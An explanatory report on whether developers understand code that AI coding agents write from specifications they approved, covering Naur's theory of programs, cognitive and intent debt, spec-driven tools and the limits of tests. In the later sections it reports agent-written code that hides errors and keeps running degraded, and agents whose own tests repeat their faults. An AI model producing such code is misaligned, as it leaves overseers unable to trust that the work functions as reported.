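# Whether people can keep understanding code that an AI agent wrote from a specification they approved

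## What it means to understand a program

In spec-first development, which vendors also sell as spec-driven development (SDD), an AI system asks a developer what a program has to do, drafts a written description, and writes the code once the developer approves the description. The developer then has a program that runs and a document they have read and agreed to, but they may still have little idea how the program works. Software researchers have begun to ask how much that matters and what a team could do about it.

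In this report, a coding agent is a large language model (a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next) with tools that let it read and write files and run programs. This is close to the definition in *Inference after coding agents* (2026). An agent breaks a goal into steps, runs the code it wrote and adjusts when something fails. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses this behavior to distinguish agents from ordinary code generation. A chat assistant answers in a window and leaves the developer to move the code into the project. The specification, or spec, is the written description of what the program must do, usually in plain language. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one.

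Developers need to understand a program mostly for maintenance, the work that comes after it first runs, from repairing faults to adding features as needs change. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft, who spent 49% of their time fixing bugs, 36% adding features and the rest making code easier to maintain, though the figures varied greatly from person to person.

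### Naur's theory of a program

Much of the current writing on the subject goes back to a 1984 keynote by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documents are secondary. Naur calls this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, someone who can state that force equals mass times acceleration, but cannot see that the law covers pendulums as well as planets, does not have a theory of Newtonian mechanics.

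Suppose a clinic has a program that texts patients the day before an appointment. Every hour, it looks up the appointments that begin 24 to 25 hours later, texts each patient and marks the appointment as done. In Naur's account, a programmer who holds the theory of this program has at least three abilities that go beyond the documents.

People who understand the clinic's program can say which of the clinic's activities each part of the code represents. They can point to the code that handles a given activity, or explain why none does. They can also justify the program's parts. For example, they might explain that it uses an hourly sweep instead of a separate timer for every appointment because receptionists move appointments all day, and a sweep always reads each appointment's current time. Naur adds that these justifications ultimately rest on the programmer's own judgement, since even someone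 who cites a design rule had to decide that the rule applied.

The remaining ability is to respond well to a request for change. Say the clinic wants surgical patients to get an extra reminder a week ahead. A programmer with the theory sees that the request resembles something the program already does. They turn the 24-hour window into a setting and know that the "done" mark must become one mark per reminder, or the first message will suppress the second. A programmer without the theory copies the sweep and edits the copy. Both versions pass the same tests, but in the second, the next person who changes how the program treats cancellations will have to change both sweeps and may miss one.

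Naur's case rests mostly on this last ability. A programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour, but only someone who holds the theory can tell which ones fit the design and which are patches that will gradually degrade it. Naur thinks programmers cannot write this theory down. He compares seeing that a new request resembles an existing feature to recognising a face or a tune, which people do without being able to state the criteria.

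Naur concludes that a program is alive while a team that holds its theory controls it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. He considers rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and would rather have a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh. Newcomers have to learn a theory by doing the work alongside someone who can already do it, much as people learn a musical instrument.

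His evidence was only two cases that he had seen or heard of first-hand. In one, the second team to work on a compiler kept misjudging its design despite having full documentation. The other involved a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults in it had worked on it for years. They relied on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers easily resolved. LaToza and colleagues found something similar at Microsoft two decades later. Developers there went to great lengths to keep a picture of the code in memory, and when they got stuck they read the code or interrupted a teammate before opening a design document. These findings are good evidence that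 teams keep the theory in their heads, but weaker evidence that they have to.

Two recent papers dispute that stronger claim directly. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside minds, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) notes that on Naur's view an agent could never learn the theory, so the programmer would have to hold all of it, but argues that well-written prose can convey a theory. Agents can change unfamiliar programs using only text, which is some evidence against Naur. But he judged a change by whether it fits the design, and a change can run correctly without fitting it.

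Margaret-Anne Storey, a researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada who studies how developers understand software, takes a position between the two camps. In a blog post from February, Storey (2026) describes the theory as spread over people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and increasingly AI agents, and adds that specifications are not enough unless a team keeps working with them. The disagreement matters for spec-first work because, if Naur is right, approvers cannot get the theory from any specification, however good it is, whereas a better document might be enough if his opponents are right.

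### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers call a programmer's knowledge of a program a mental model. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 187 publications and found broad agreement on the basics. A mental model is an internal representation that lets a programmer explain what a program does and predict what it will do, partly by simulating it mentally. Models vary in accuracy and completeness, so a programmer can know some aspects of a program very well and others hardly at all. Knowledge of a program can usefully be divided into four kinds.

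| Kind of knowledge | Question it answers | In the clinic's program |
|---|---|---|
| What the program should do | Which behaviour counts as correct? | Each patient gets one text the day before |
| How it does it | Which steps and data produce that behaviour? | An hourly sweep, a one-hour window, a "done" mark |
| Why its makers built it that way (the rationale) | What did they reject, and what constrained them? | Appointments move, so individual timers would go stale |
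| Where things are | Which part of the code would a change touch? | The window is in the scheduling code, the wording in a template |

The first three kinds roughly match a division in *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) between what code should do, what it does and what its author intended. The fourth comes from the studies that Heinonen and colleagues reviewed, in which programmers worked to find out which elements mattered for a task and where they were. A specification supplies the first kind by design and may supply some of the third. Anyone who reads the code can learn the second and fourth from it, but the code doesn't show which alternatives were rejected.

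Connections between the kinds matter too. Wyrich cites an older model by Letovsky, in which a programmer's mental model holds the program's goals, its implementation and an explanation of how they are linked. An approver could know every requirement and even read the code without being able to tell which lines serve which requirement. Wyrich also cites a distinction between weak mental models, which cover what each part does, and strong ones, which cover how the parts affect each other while the program runs. For example, a strong model would cover how the clinic's "done" mark would block a second reminder.

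Heinonen and colleagues report that programmers learn implementation details only when a task calls for them. Wyrich accordingly defines comprehension as an "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", where the degree has to be judged against the developer's goals. Wyrich also cautions that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension mostly found that they do not correlate, so a person's score on a quiz about a program may be a poor predictor of whether they could repair it.

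### Cognitive, comprehension and intent debt

Storey teaches an entrepreneurship course in which student teams build software over a semester. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make progress because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey discussed the problem with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

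The students' first diagnosis is usually called technical debt, a metaphor from the early 1990s for shortcuts in code that save time now but take more time later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds cognitive debt, which exists in people, and intent debt, which is in the documents around the code. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system until the members' mental models no longer let them reason about it and change it safely. Intent debt is the absence or decay of explicit goals, constraints and rationale, because nobody wrote them down or nobody updated them.

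Comprehension debt means nearly the same thing as cognitive debt, but writers use it mostly for one person's lack of understanding of particular code. In Storey's paper it is the growing gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) ties it to developers accepting code before they can explain, modify and maintain it safely, knowing that they are putting off understanding it. Usage is not settled, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in a person's own mental engagement and skill. That is a different problem, because a developer can lose none of that engagement or skill and still not understand a program they have never looked at.

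How well a project is documented does not determine how well its developers understand it. In *The Missing Stop Sign*, Storey (2026) compares a small start-up team to a rural crossroads without a sign, where the locals all know who goes first. Everyone on the team understands the project, so cognitive debt is low, but almost nothing is written down, so intent debt is high. This causes trouble when a newcomer joins, and a coding agent is a newcomer at every session. Storey's next post (2026) describes the reverse, a project with recorded decisions, specifications and diagrams whose developers still cannot form a coherent picture of it. Storey argues that mental models come more from working with a system than from reading about it. An approver who has an accurate specification and little else could easily be in the same position as those developers.

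*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding that a person or team has available and the understanding that their present or future work on the software requires. How much they need to understand therefore depends on the work. A developer who will discard a prototype next week may need to know nothing about how it works inside, while whoever takes the call when patients stop getting their texts needs to know a good deal. One person's ignorance is not a debt as long as they can reach a colleague who understands the software, but an approver who works alone with an agent has no such colleague.

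Under this definition, nobody can say on the day of approval how large the debt is, because nobody knows which changes people will want next year. People who expect agents to make those changes too can accept the definition and still conclude that a developer needs to know very little about the code. Storey's paper reports this view, along with the comparison its supporters make to managers, who have always had to trust their teams.

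### What coding agents change

Long before AI wrote code, developers called libraries (ready-made code from elsewhere) without fully understanding them, pasted in answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and inherited systems from people who had left. Storey cites field research from the 1980s in which no single developer understood a whole system. Projects got by because team members understood enough between them.

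A library has authors, and an inherited system once had a team that knew it, but code from an agent may never have had anyone who understood it. If an agent writes a program, ends its session and keeps nothing, the program could be dead in Naur's terms on the day it ships, without ever having been alive. In spec-first work, the approver still knows what the program is for and can relate it to the world at least in outline, so calling it dead would be too strong.

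Storey says the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Agents produce code faster than people can read it. The code may also be tidy and pass its tests, so nothing looks wrong until someone makes a change and gets an unexpected result, or avoids making the change at all. Some practitioners answer that this is merely poor engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle but thinks the incentives have shifted, and that when new structure takes almost no effort to produce, even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately for its understanding to keep up.

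When an agent writes the code, developers also lose a side benefit of writing it themselves. A developer who writes a program by hand, even a messy one, has to work out what it is doing, and Storey argues that this effort gives the developer at least a partial mental model. Some of the practitioners Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed call this "understand-while-coding". According to Heinonen and colleagues, programmers designing something new start from a rough idea of its main parts and expand it step by step into something concrete, mentally simulating it as they go.

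Each of those steps raises questions. To write the clinic's hourly sweep, a programmer has to write the condition that selects appointments 24 to 25 hours away, and may well wonder about a patient who books at noon for nine the next morning. That appointment is only 21 hours away, so the sweep will never select it. A programmer who doesn't think of this may find out later from a missing message, and will then correct their mental model along with the code. When an agent writes the sweep, it may handle the case or miss it, but either way nothing has prompted the developer who approved the specification to think about it. The agent also reads its own error messages and fixes its own mistakes, so the developer doesn't learn from them.

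This explanation is plausible, but the older research cannot confirm that it holds for work with agents. The publications in the review by Heinonen and colleagues end in 2020, and many of the studies used languages such as BASIC, Fortran and Pascal, mostly in laboratories. Their account does suggest that spec-first work might preserve the first stage of building a mental model of a new program, when programmers gather requirements from customers and colleagues. Answering an agent's questions calls for some of the same thinking. The agent takes over at the next stage, where the rough idea becomes concrete.

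## How an agent's interview becomes an approved specification

Suppose the clinic does not have its reminder program yet, and a developer gives a coding agent one line: "Text patients the day before their appointment." Between the approved specification and the code, the agent usually writes a technical plan and a list of tasks. The agent writes nearly every document, while the developer contributes the request, answers, corrections and approvals.

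### From a one-line request to code

Spec Kit, a toolkit from the code-hosting company GitHub, adds this workflow to existing coding agents. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the developer writes a short prompt about what the program should do and why, without technical details, and the agent turns it into a full specification. The developer can then run a command called "clarify", which makes the agent look for gaps, ask up to five questions and write the answers into the specification, according to SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy of the command's template. In Codestandup's *GitHub Spec Kit Tutorial*, which builds a calendar file generator, one question was about recurring events and offered three options. The step is optional. The quick start in GitHub's *Spec Kit* goes straight from specification to plan, and an adapted template, skills.sh's *speckit-clarify*,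 lets a developer skip the questions after a warning that rework becomes more likely.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can question the developer before it builds anything. For larger features, Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends starting with a minimal prompt and asking Claude, the underlying model, to interview the developer about implementation, the user interface, edge cases and trade-offs. The developer then opens a fresh session, in which Claude builds from the finished specification. Claude writes both the questions and the possible answers. Each use of the question tool covers one to four questions with two to four options each, according to Anthropic's documentation, and an application can add a free-text field. At the clinic, Claude might ask what to do when a patient books less than 24 hours ahead, and offer to text at once, send nothing or have the receptionist call.

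In Kiro, Amazon's tool, the answer becomes a written requirement. Under Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent writes a requirements document made of user stories, acceptance criteria and edge cases. Its sentences follow a fixed pattern, such as "WHEN a patient books less than 24 hours ahead, THE SYSTEM SHALL send the reminder at once." The developer checks the document for missing cases, adds them and confirms it. The agent then writes a design document covering the program's components, data, error handling and tests. Once the developer has reviewed the technical approach and confirmed the design, the agent writes a task list. It starts on the code when the developer tells it to.

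Confirming a document can take very little effort. Kiro's *Using specs for complex work* tells developers that they can respond to the design with detailed feedback or just type something like "LGTM" (looks good to me). Kiro's *Quick Spec* describes a mode without these approvals, in which the agent asks its questions at the start and then produces all three documents in one pass. Kiro recommends this mode for familiar features and the standard workflow for high-stakes or unfamiliar work. A developer who uses Quick Spec may do all of their thinking about a feature while answering the questions.

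In OpenSpec, an open-source tool, the agent writes a proposal, specifications, a design and a task list, according to the tool's *spec-driven* workflow file. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the documentation of five tools and found that OpenSpec requires no approval. With Superpowers, a set of open-source instructions for coding agents, the developer is more involved, as the agent draws a specification out of a conversation and presents the design in short pieces for the developer to approve.

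In Claude Code, the developer normally approves a plan. In plan mode, Claude can read the code but cannot edit it until the developer accepts a written plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the developer's choices once the plan is ready: approve it and let Claude work without routine prompts, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning. Sessions now usually start in auto mode, where a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the developer. Auto mode also encourages Claude to work without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks them when the developer's prompt depends on such questions. A developer who wants an interview may therefore have to request one.

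| Tool | What the agent writes | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | Specification, plan, task list | Start each step; answering questions is optional |
| Kiro, standard | Requirements, design, task list | Confirm each document before the next |
| Kiro, Quick Spec | The same three documents | Answer questions at the start |
| OpenSpec | Proposal, specifications, design, task list | Start the work; no approval required |
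| Claude Code, plan mode | A plan, and a specification on request | Approve the plan before Claude edits code |

The most demanding instructions are in Anthropic's course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*. The engineer asks what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. They keep revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could build the change from the plan alone. This is a good standard for a plan, but an engineer could approve a plan that meets it without being able to explain it to a colleague.

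### How long a specification lasts

Once the code exists, a team has to decide what to do with the specification. Böckeler (2025) distinguished three levels in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. At the lowest, "spec-first", the developer uses a specification for one task and writes a new one for the next change. A "spec-anchored" team keeps the specification beside the code and edits it as the feature changes. With "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, and an agent regenerates the code.

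Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools in September 2025. She judged Kiro and Spec Kit to be at the lowest level, even though GitHub described Spec Kit's specifications as living documents. Tessl, the company behind the third tool, was exploring spec-as-source, and the tool's generated files carried a do-not-edit comment. When she generated code several times from one Tessl specification, the results differed, so she had to keep making the specification more precise.

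The levels affect understanding by determining what developers have reason to reread. An approver may read a single-use specification only once. A spec-anchored team rereads its specifications whenever a feature changes, which refreshes its knowledge of what the program should do. Under spec-as-source, the approver has no routine reason to open the code.

Reading the specification was already a problem in Böckeler's trials. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a modest feature that she wrote, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files". The agent also ignored its own notes on existing classes and generated those classes again, so reading the documents carefully would not have told her what was in the code. These were one expert's trials, and the tools have changed since, but developers interviewed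 a year later made similar complaints.

### What developers do with specifications

Those interviews are part of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Google that spoke to 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight of the practitioners had released a spec-first tool of their own. The researchers treated these toolmakers' accounts as the prescribed way of working and compared the practice of the other 13 with it. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments.

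People's accounts of their work can differ from what they do, so the researchers also collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories (project folders with their change histories). Almost all the files dated from 2025 or later. The researchers selected 266 repositories from these and a separate collection of Kiro documents. Each had at least ten stars from GitHub users, an open-source licence and at least ten saved changes to its specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in this sample. The repository figures therefore describe popular open-source projects that mostly use one tool, and companies' private projects may differ.

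Toolmakers and users disagreed about what belongs in a specification. Six of the eight toolmakers limited it to what the program should do and put how to build it elsewhere. Eleven of the 13 users included implementation details, routinely or when they thought the agent would otherwise get a difficult part wrong. The files mostly match the users' practice. The researchers had a language model judge 1,000 documents from the sample and estimated that nearly all specifications state requirements, while 77.6% also contain implementation detail. In 58.2%, that detail fills a section or more. Most of the specifications with such detail name specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

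An approver could learn something about how the program works by reading such a document. However, six of the 13 users read specifications only in part, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* offers some support for delegating, since it lists having a second Claude review the plan among the habits of the company's own team. Three users and four toolmakers read specifications in full. The researchers observed that these seven typically worked in organisations where several people, such as product managers and senior engineers, took part in review. Some of those who approved every phase of a change had only skimmed the document.

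Nearly all the participants supplied the intent, had an agent draft the specification, and corrected the result. They wrote specifications themselves mainly for the most uncertain work. In the repositories, 98.3% of spec files have a single recorded author, and in 63% of the projects only one person has ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. The records don't show who read a document or discussed it elsewhere. They also identify authors by the account that saved the file, so a specification that an agent drafted can appear under a developer's name.

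Agarwal and colleagues also found that 81.5% of the spec files had no recorded changes after they were first saved. The proportion was 47% for the OpenSpec documents that are supposed to describe a program's current behaviour, and 95% for OpenSpec's archived records of individual changes. The researchers warn that their histories lose track of a file when it moves, as every OpenSpec change does when it is archived, so the true number of revisions is higher. Among the practitioners, ten kept the specification up to date, six added a record for each change, and three threw the specification away once the code was done.

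A specification and its code can diverge in two ways, which the study illustrates with a login session. If the specification requires the session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent builds one that lasts 60, the researchers call the mismatch implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody corrects the specification, the mismatch is spec decay. Fourteen of the 21 participants reported that their specifications and code had diverged. Some ran scheduled agent reviews or tests to detect this, but finding a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong, so somebody has to remember or work out what the team wanted.

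The way people use these tools probably makes decay worse. Most skip the workflow for small tasks, bugs and urgent repairs, so behaviour can change without anyone opening the specification. The implementation details that users like to add also go out of date sooner than requirements do, because a developer can rename a function without changing anything the clinic's patients would notice. The study didn't measure how often decay happens, though, and the number of recorded changes to a specification doesn't show whether it is still accurate.

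Even an up-to-date specification may omit the reasons for the program's design. Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived change records are agent-drafted descriptions of what changed. They also note that no participant described a tool that presents alternative designs or records the rejected ones. Anthropic's lesson tells engineers to ask about rejected options, but its sample plan has no section for the answers.

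Eighteen participants said that specifications made the agent's work more reliable, but models also improved over the same months, and the participants couldn't separate the two effects. On Reddit, a team that compared spec-driven work with direct prompting reported that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that it produced better code.

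### What an approver learns by answering

The interview may help the developer, whether or not it helps the agent. Four participants said the process clarified their own thinking, and five others said that reading an agent's draft exposed gaps in what they had asked for. One toolmaker said that the "act of authoring a specification clarifies the objective even to yourself". A few participants found it a burden to put everything into words.

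Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit people feel from writing a specification could come from "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an AI's output, and that any habit of planning before delegating would do the same. They propose comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one that the researchers withhold from the agent, and developers who write none. Nobody has run that experiment, and it would have to test the developers as well as the code to show whether writing a specification improved their understanding.

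How much a developer has to think about a question depends on whether they type an answer or choose from a list. Suppose the agent asks what should happen when a patient books less than 24 hours ahead. A developer who has to type an answer must work out what the clinic would want, and may wonder whether a text is any use to someone who booked by phone a minute ago. If the agent offers three options, it has already worked out the possible answers. The developer can still weigh them carefully, or can pick the first because it looks reasonable. Either way, the developer has made the decision the tool needs, and the specification will contain the same sentence.

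The developer hasn't decided anything the agent didn't ask about. Spec Kit's five questions cannot cover every ambiguity in a large feature. The agent fills in the rest with assumptions, which the developer can find only by reading the draft or the code. Most of the users in the study read only part of the specifications or handed the review to agents, so some of these assumptions probably end up in the program without anyone having chosen them.

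Research on memory gives some reason to prefer typed answers. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf had people either read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or produce the second word from its first letter and a rule. People remembered the words they produced better than the words they only read. A later review of 86 studies by Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) found a moderate average advantage of 0.4 standard deviations. By analogy, an approver should remember a rule they formulated better than one they read in the agent's draft. The 1978 study doesn't show how well an approver would remember an option picked from a menu, because picking falls somewhere between producing an answer and reading one.

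These experiments mostly used words and short memory tests, so the same advantage may not hold for a software decision six months later. When Slamecka and Graf tested recognition, the benefit also covered only the words people had produced, not the cue words printed beside them. An approver's answers produce requirements, so any gain in memory would mostly be for what the program should do. The agent still works out the hourly sweep and the "done" mark, and the developer at best reads about them.

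Answering questions may also make developers feel they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, then to write out step by step how each one worked and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown them how little they knew. The psychologists called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it for facts such as the names of capital cities, and essentially none for procedures such as baking cookies. One explanation they offered is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works.

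An approver could easily make that mistake, because they have discussed the program at length and can correctly say what it does for late bookings, cancellations and surgical patients. Suppose a patient books at the last minute, gets a text at once and then moves the appointment to the following week. If the immediate text set the "done" mark and nothing clears it, the hourly sweep will skip the new appointment. A developer who tried to explain how the program handles this patient would find out whether they knew about the mark.

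Rozenblit and Keil's participants were not programmers, and they were rating familiar objects they had never built. Developers might be more aware of what they don't know, because they regularly find out they were wrong when a program breaks. Or the hours they spend on a specification might make them more confident than they would be about a zip. No study has measured the illusion in people approving specifications. According to the tools' documentation, approval doesn't require the kind of explanation that reduced the illusion in the laboratory. Kiro accepts "LGTM" and Claude Code accepts a keypress. In Anthropic's lesson, the engineer questions Claude about the plan before accepting it, so Claude gives the explanations.

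## What an accurate specification and passing tests leave unknown

Many programs can usually satisfy the same accurate specification. The agent chooses one, and passing tests may not show the approver which it chose.

### One specification, two designs

Suppose a shop's specification says that the program must retry a failed card payment 1 minute after the first failure, 5 minutes after the second and 25 minutes after the third. In Design A, the program works out all three retry times when the payment first fails, and saves them. In Design B, it saves only the next retry time. Whenever the payment fails again, it looks up the next delay in its settings and works out a new time.

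The tests replace the card company with a stand-in that immediately declines every payment. If a payment fails at 12:00, the tests check that it is retried at 12:01, 12:06 and 12:31. Both designs retry at those times, so both pass.

One day a payment fails at 12:00, and every retry fails at once too. At 12:03 the card company is overloaded, so someone at the shop changes the delays to 2, 10 and 60 minutes.

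| | First retry | Second retry | Last retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 12:01 | 12:06 | 12:31 |
| Design B | 12:01 | 12:06 | 13:06 |

Under Design A, the program saved the 12:31 retry time at noon and doesn't read the delays again for this payment. Under Design B, it set the 12:06 retry at 12:01, using the old delays, but when that retry fails, it reads the new 60-minute delay. A third design could save only the time of the latest failure and check every minute whether the current delay has passed. Its last two retries would be at 12:11 and 13:11.

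The specification doesn't mention payments that are already waiting when the delays change. Design B takes some load off the card company, which was the shop's reason for changing the delays. Design A is better if someone has already told the customer that the last attempt will come at 12:31. An approver who knows only the specification can't tell which design the program uses.

### How many designs fit

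If a specification leaves *k* independent two-way choices open, 2^*k* designs fit it, so ten choices allow 1,024. There are fewer when one choice limits another, as often happens in real programs. Answers to ten questions, one for each choice, would tell an approver which design they have. But nobody has written those questions down, and a developer who has never thought about changing the delays halfway through doesn't know to ask about it.

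*VeriLadder* (2026) measured how similar code is when its behaviour is identical. It studied hardware, where engineers describe circuits in code and software can prove that two circuits behave identically. Models rebuilt circuits from descriptions of their behaviour. Across 11,247 designs with a rebuilt circuit that a checker had confirmed as equivalent, the median similarity between the new code and the original was 0.24, and only 6% had a rebuild with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Some of the difference may come from names and layout, and results for circuits may not apply to payment systems, but code with identical behaviour could clearly be very different.

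Agents don't pick among the possible designs at random, though. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four agents add a feature to a small task-management program. The task involved six choices with two acceptable options each, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either. When the project contained no similar code, all four agents favoured the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

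The location of that code mattered. When three files dealing with tasks used the less favoured option, agents adopted it 96% of the time, compared with 4% when the three files dealt with projects, a neighbouring part of the same program. A developer who knew the agent's habits and the surrounding files could therefore often guess what it would do, at least for small choices like these. An approver who had read only the specification would find this much harder.

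### Choices agents usually make alone

Some choices come up in almost any program, and specifications often leave them open. The payment program involves at least five.

| Choice | Two ways to build it | When the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data layout | Save all three retry times, or only the next one | The shop changes the delays |
| Error handling | If the card company doesn't answer, count a failed payment or raise an alarm | The card company has an outage |
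| Ordering | Charge the card and then record the attempt, or record it first | The program crashes between the two steps |
| Dependencies | Use a ready-made scheduling library, or write the timing code | The library changes or turns out to have a security flaw |
| Duplication | Call the project's existing code for charging cards, or write a second version | Someone repairs one version and misses the other |

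The order of two lines of code, one that charges the card and one that records the attempt, matters if the program crashes between them. If the program charges the card first, it may charge the customer again when it restarts. If it records the attempt first, it may skip that retry altogether. A test that never crashes the program between those two lines will pass either way.

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents making larger choices too. In seconds, and without recording any reasons, they choose databases, frameworks (the ready-made foundations of an application) and the boundaries between parts of a program. The researchers had Claude Code build three customer-service chatbots. A prompt for a chatbot that answers questions from a list produced 141 lines of code. A prompt that asked for replies in a fixed data format produced 472 lines,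 including code to check the format, try again and fall back on something else. A prompt that gave the chatbot tools, such as one for looking up accounts, produced 827 lines and a database. The prompts asked for different things, so the comparison can't show how much designs vary under one specification. The researchers present it as an illustration, which is useful because a developer could write any of those prompts without thinking about retries or databases.

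Error handling may be where an agent's choice is hardest to notice. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI-generated code, describes programs that pass their tests but, when something goes wrong, hide the error and keep running in a degraded state. Engineers see this pattern after working with AI coding tools for a while. In the payment program, the retries could stop during an outage without anyone knowing until customers call.

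The evidence on duplication is better. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 programming projects, each with five successive requests. The requests described behaviour and did not name the existing code that would help, but from the second request on they listed the functions the agent had written earlier. Agents had duplicated the logic of an existing function in 13.8% of the projects by the end of the first request and in 50.8% by the end of the fifth, while the proportion of tests they passed barely changed. This count can only rise, because a project stays in it after a single duplicate. But agents also reused less of their own earlier code as the work went on, even though they opened almost all of it.

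Dependencies are less of a concern, at least in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. Agents added code that loads a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% brought a new library into the project. In a new project, however, somebody has to choose all the libraries, and a few such projects accounted for much of the variety of libraries in the study.

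Agents do not always make a program's structure worse. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of recognised signs of poor architecture after Java projects adopted agents. But an approver can be unaware of a good design as easily as a bad one.

### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows that the program gave the right result for the input somebody chose. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function, Max, that should return the largest number in a list. Its test gives Max the list 1, 3, 2 and expects 3. A correct function passes this test, but so does one that always returns 3 or one that returns the middle item.

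The payment tests cover immediate refusals and delays that never change. A test that changed the delays at 12:03 would distinguish Design A from Design B, but somebody has to think of it. Osmani (2026) makes the same point in *Comprehension Debt* with the example of an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it. Nobody writes a test for that because it doesn't occur to anyone that it could happen.

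More tests help, but a developer can't easily tell how many are enough. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) prove in *Skeleton Coding* that the number can depend on the program's internal structure, which the agent normally chooses. They construct two structures for the same task, each allowing 2^*d* programs that all behave differently. With one structure, every test rules out half of the remaining programs, so *d* tests find the right one. With the other, a test rules out at most one program, so the developer needs 2^*d* − 1 tests.

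For *d* = 10, the first structure needs ten tests and the second needs 1,023. Suppose the developer writes only ten, and the agent uses the second structure. If the agent is equally likely to write any program that passes, its chance of writing the right one is 1 in 1,014. This case is deliberately extreme, and real agents are much more likely to write a sensible program than one that picks at random. But a developer still has to know something about the program's structure to judge whether the tests are thorough.

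Some differences between programs never show up in their results, however many tests a team writes. Two versions of the payment program could always behave identically even though one contains a second copy of the card-charging code. Both would pass or both would fail any test of their results. Golatkar and colleagues express this as a limit on probability. If only a quarter of the correctly behaving programs an agent might write are also easy to maintain, a program that passes every possible test has at most a one-in-four chance of being easy to maintain. Tests of speed or memory use, or tools that inspect the code itself, can detect some of the differences that tests of output miss.

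Mathematical proof has a similar limit. A verifier can prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the verifier will accept it.

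### When the agent also writes the tests

In spec-first work, the agent often writes both the code and the tests. If it misunderstood the specification when writing the code, it may repeat the mistake in the tests.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short exercises, then had the models write tests. When a model wrote its tests in the same session as the faulty program, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new session with only the task description, they caught 25%. In both cases the tests ran nearly all of the code's lines, so a developer who checked only line coverage would have seen no difference. Giving the models both the description and the code was barely better than giving them the code alone.

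The researchers chose faults that were hard to catch and used fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to current agents on real projects. But the effect was in the same direction for all five models, and asking them to reason step by step before writing the tests didn't remove it.

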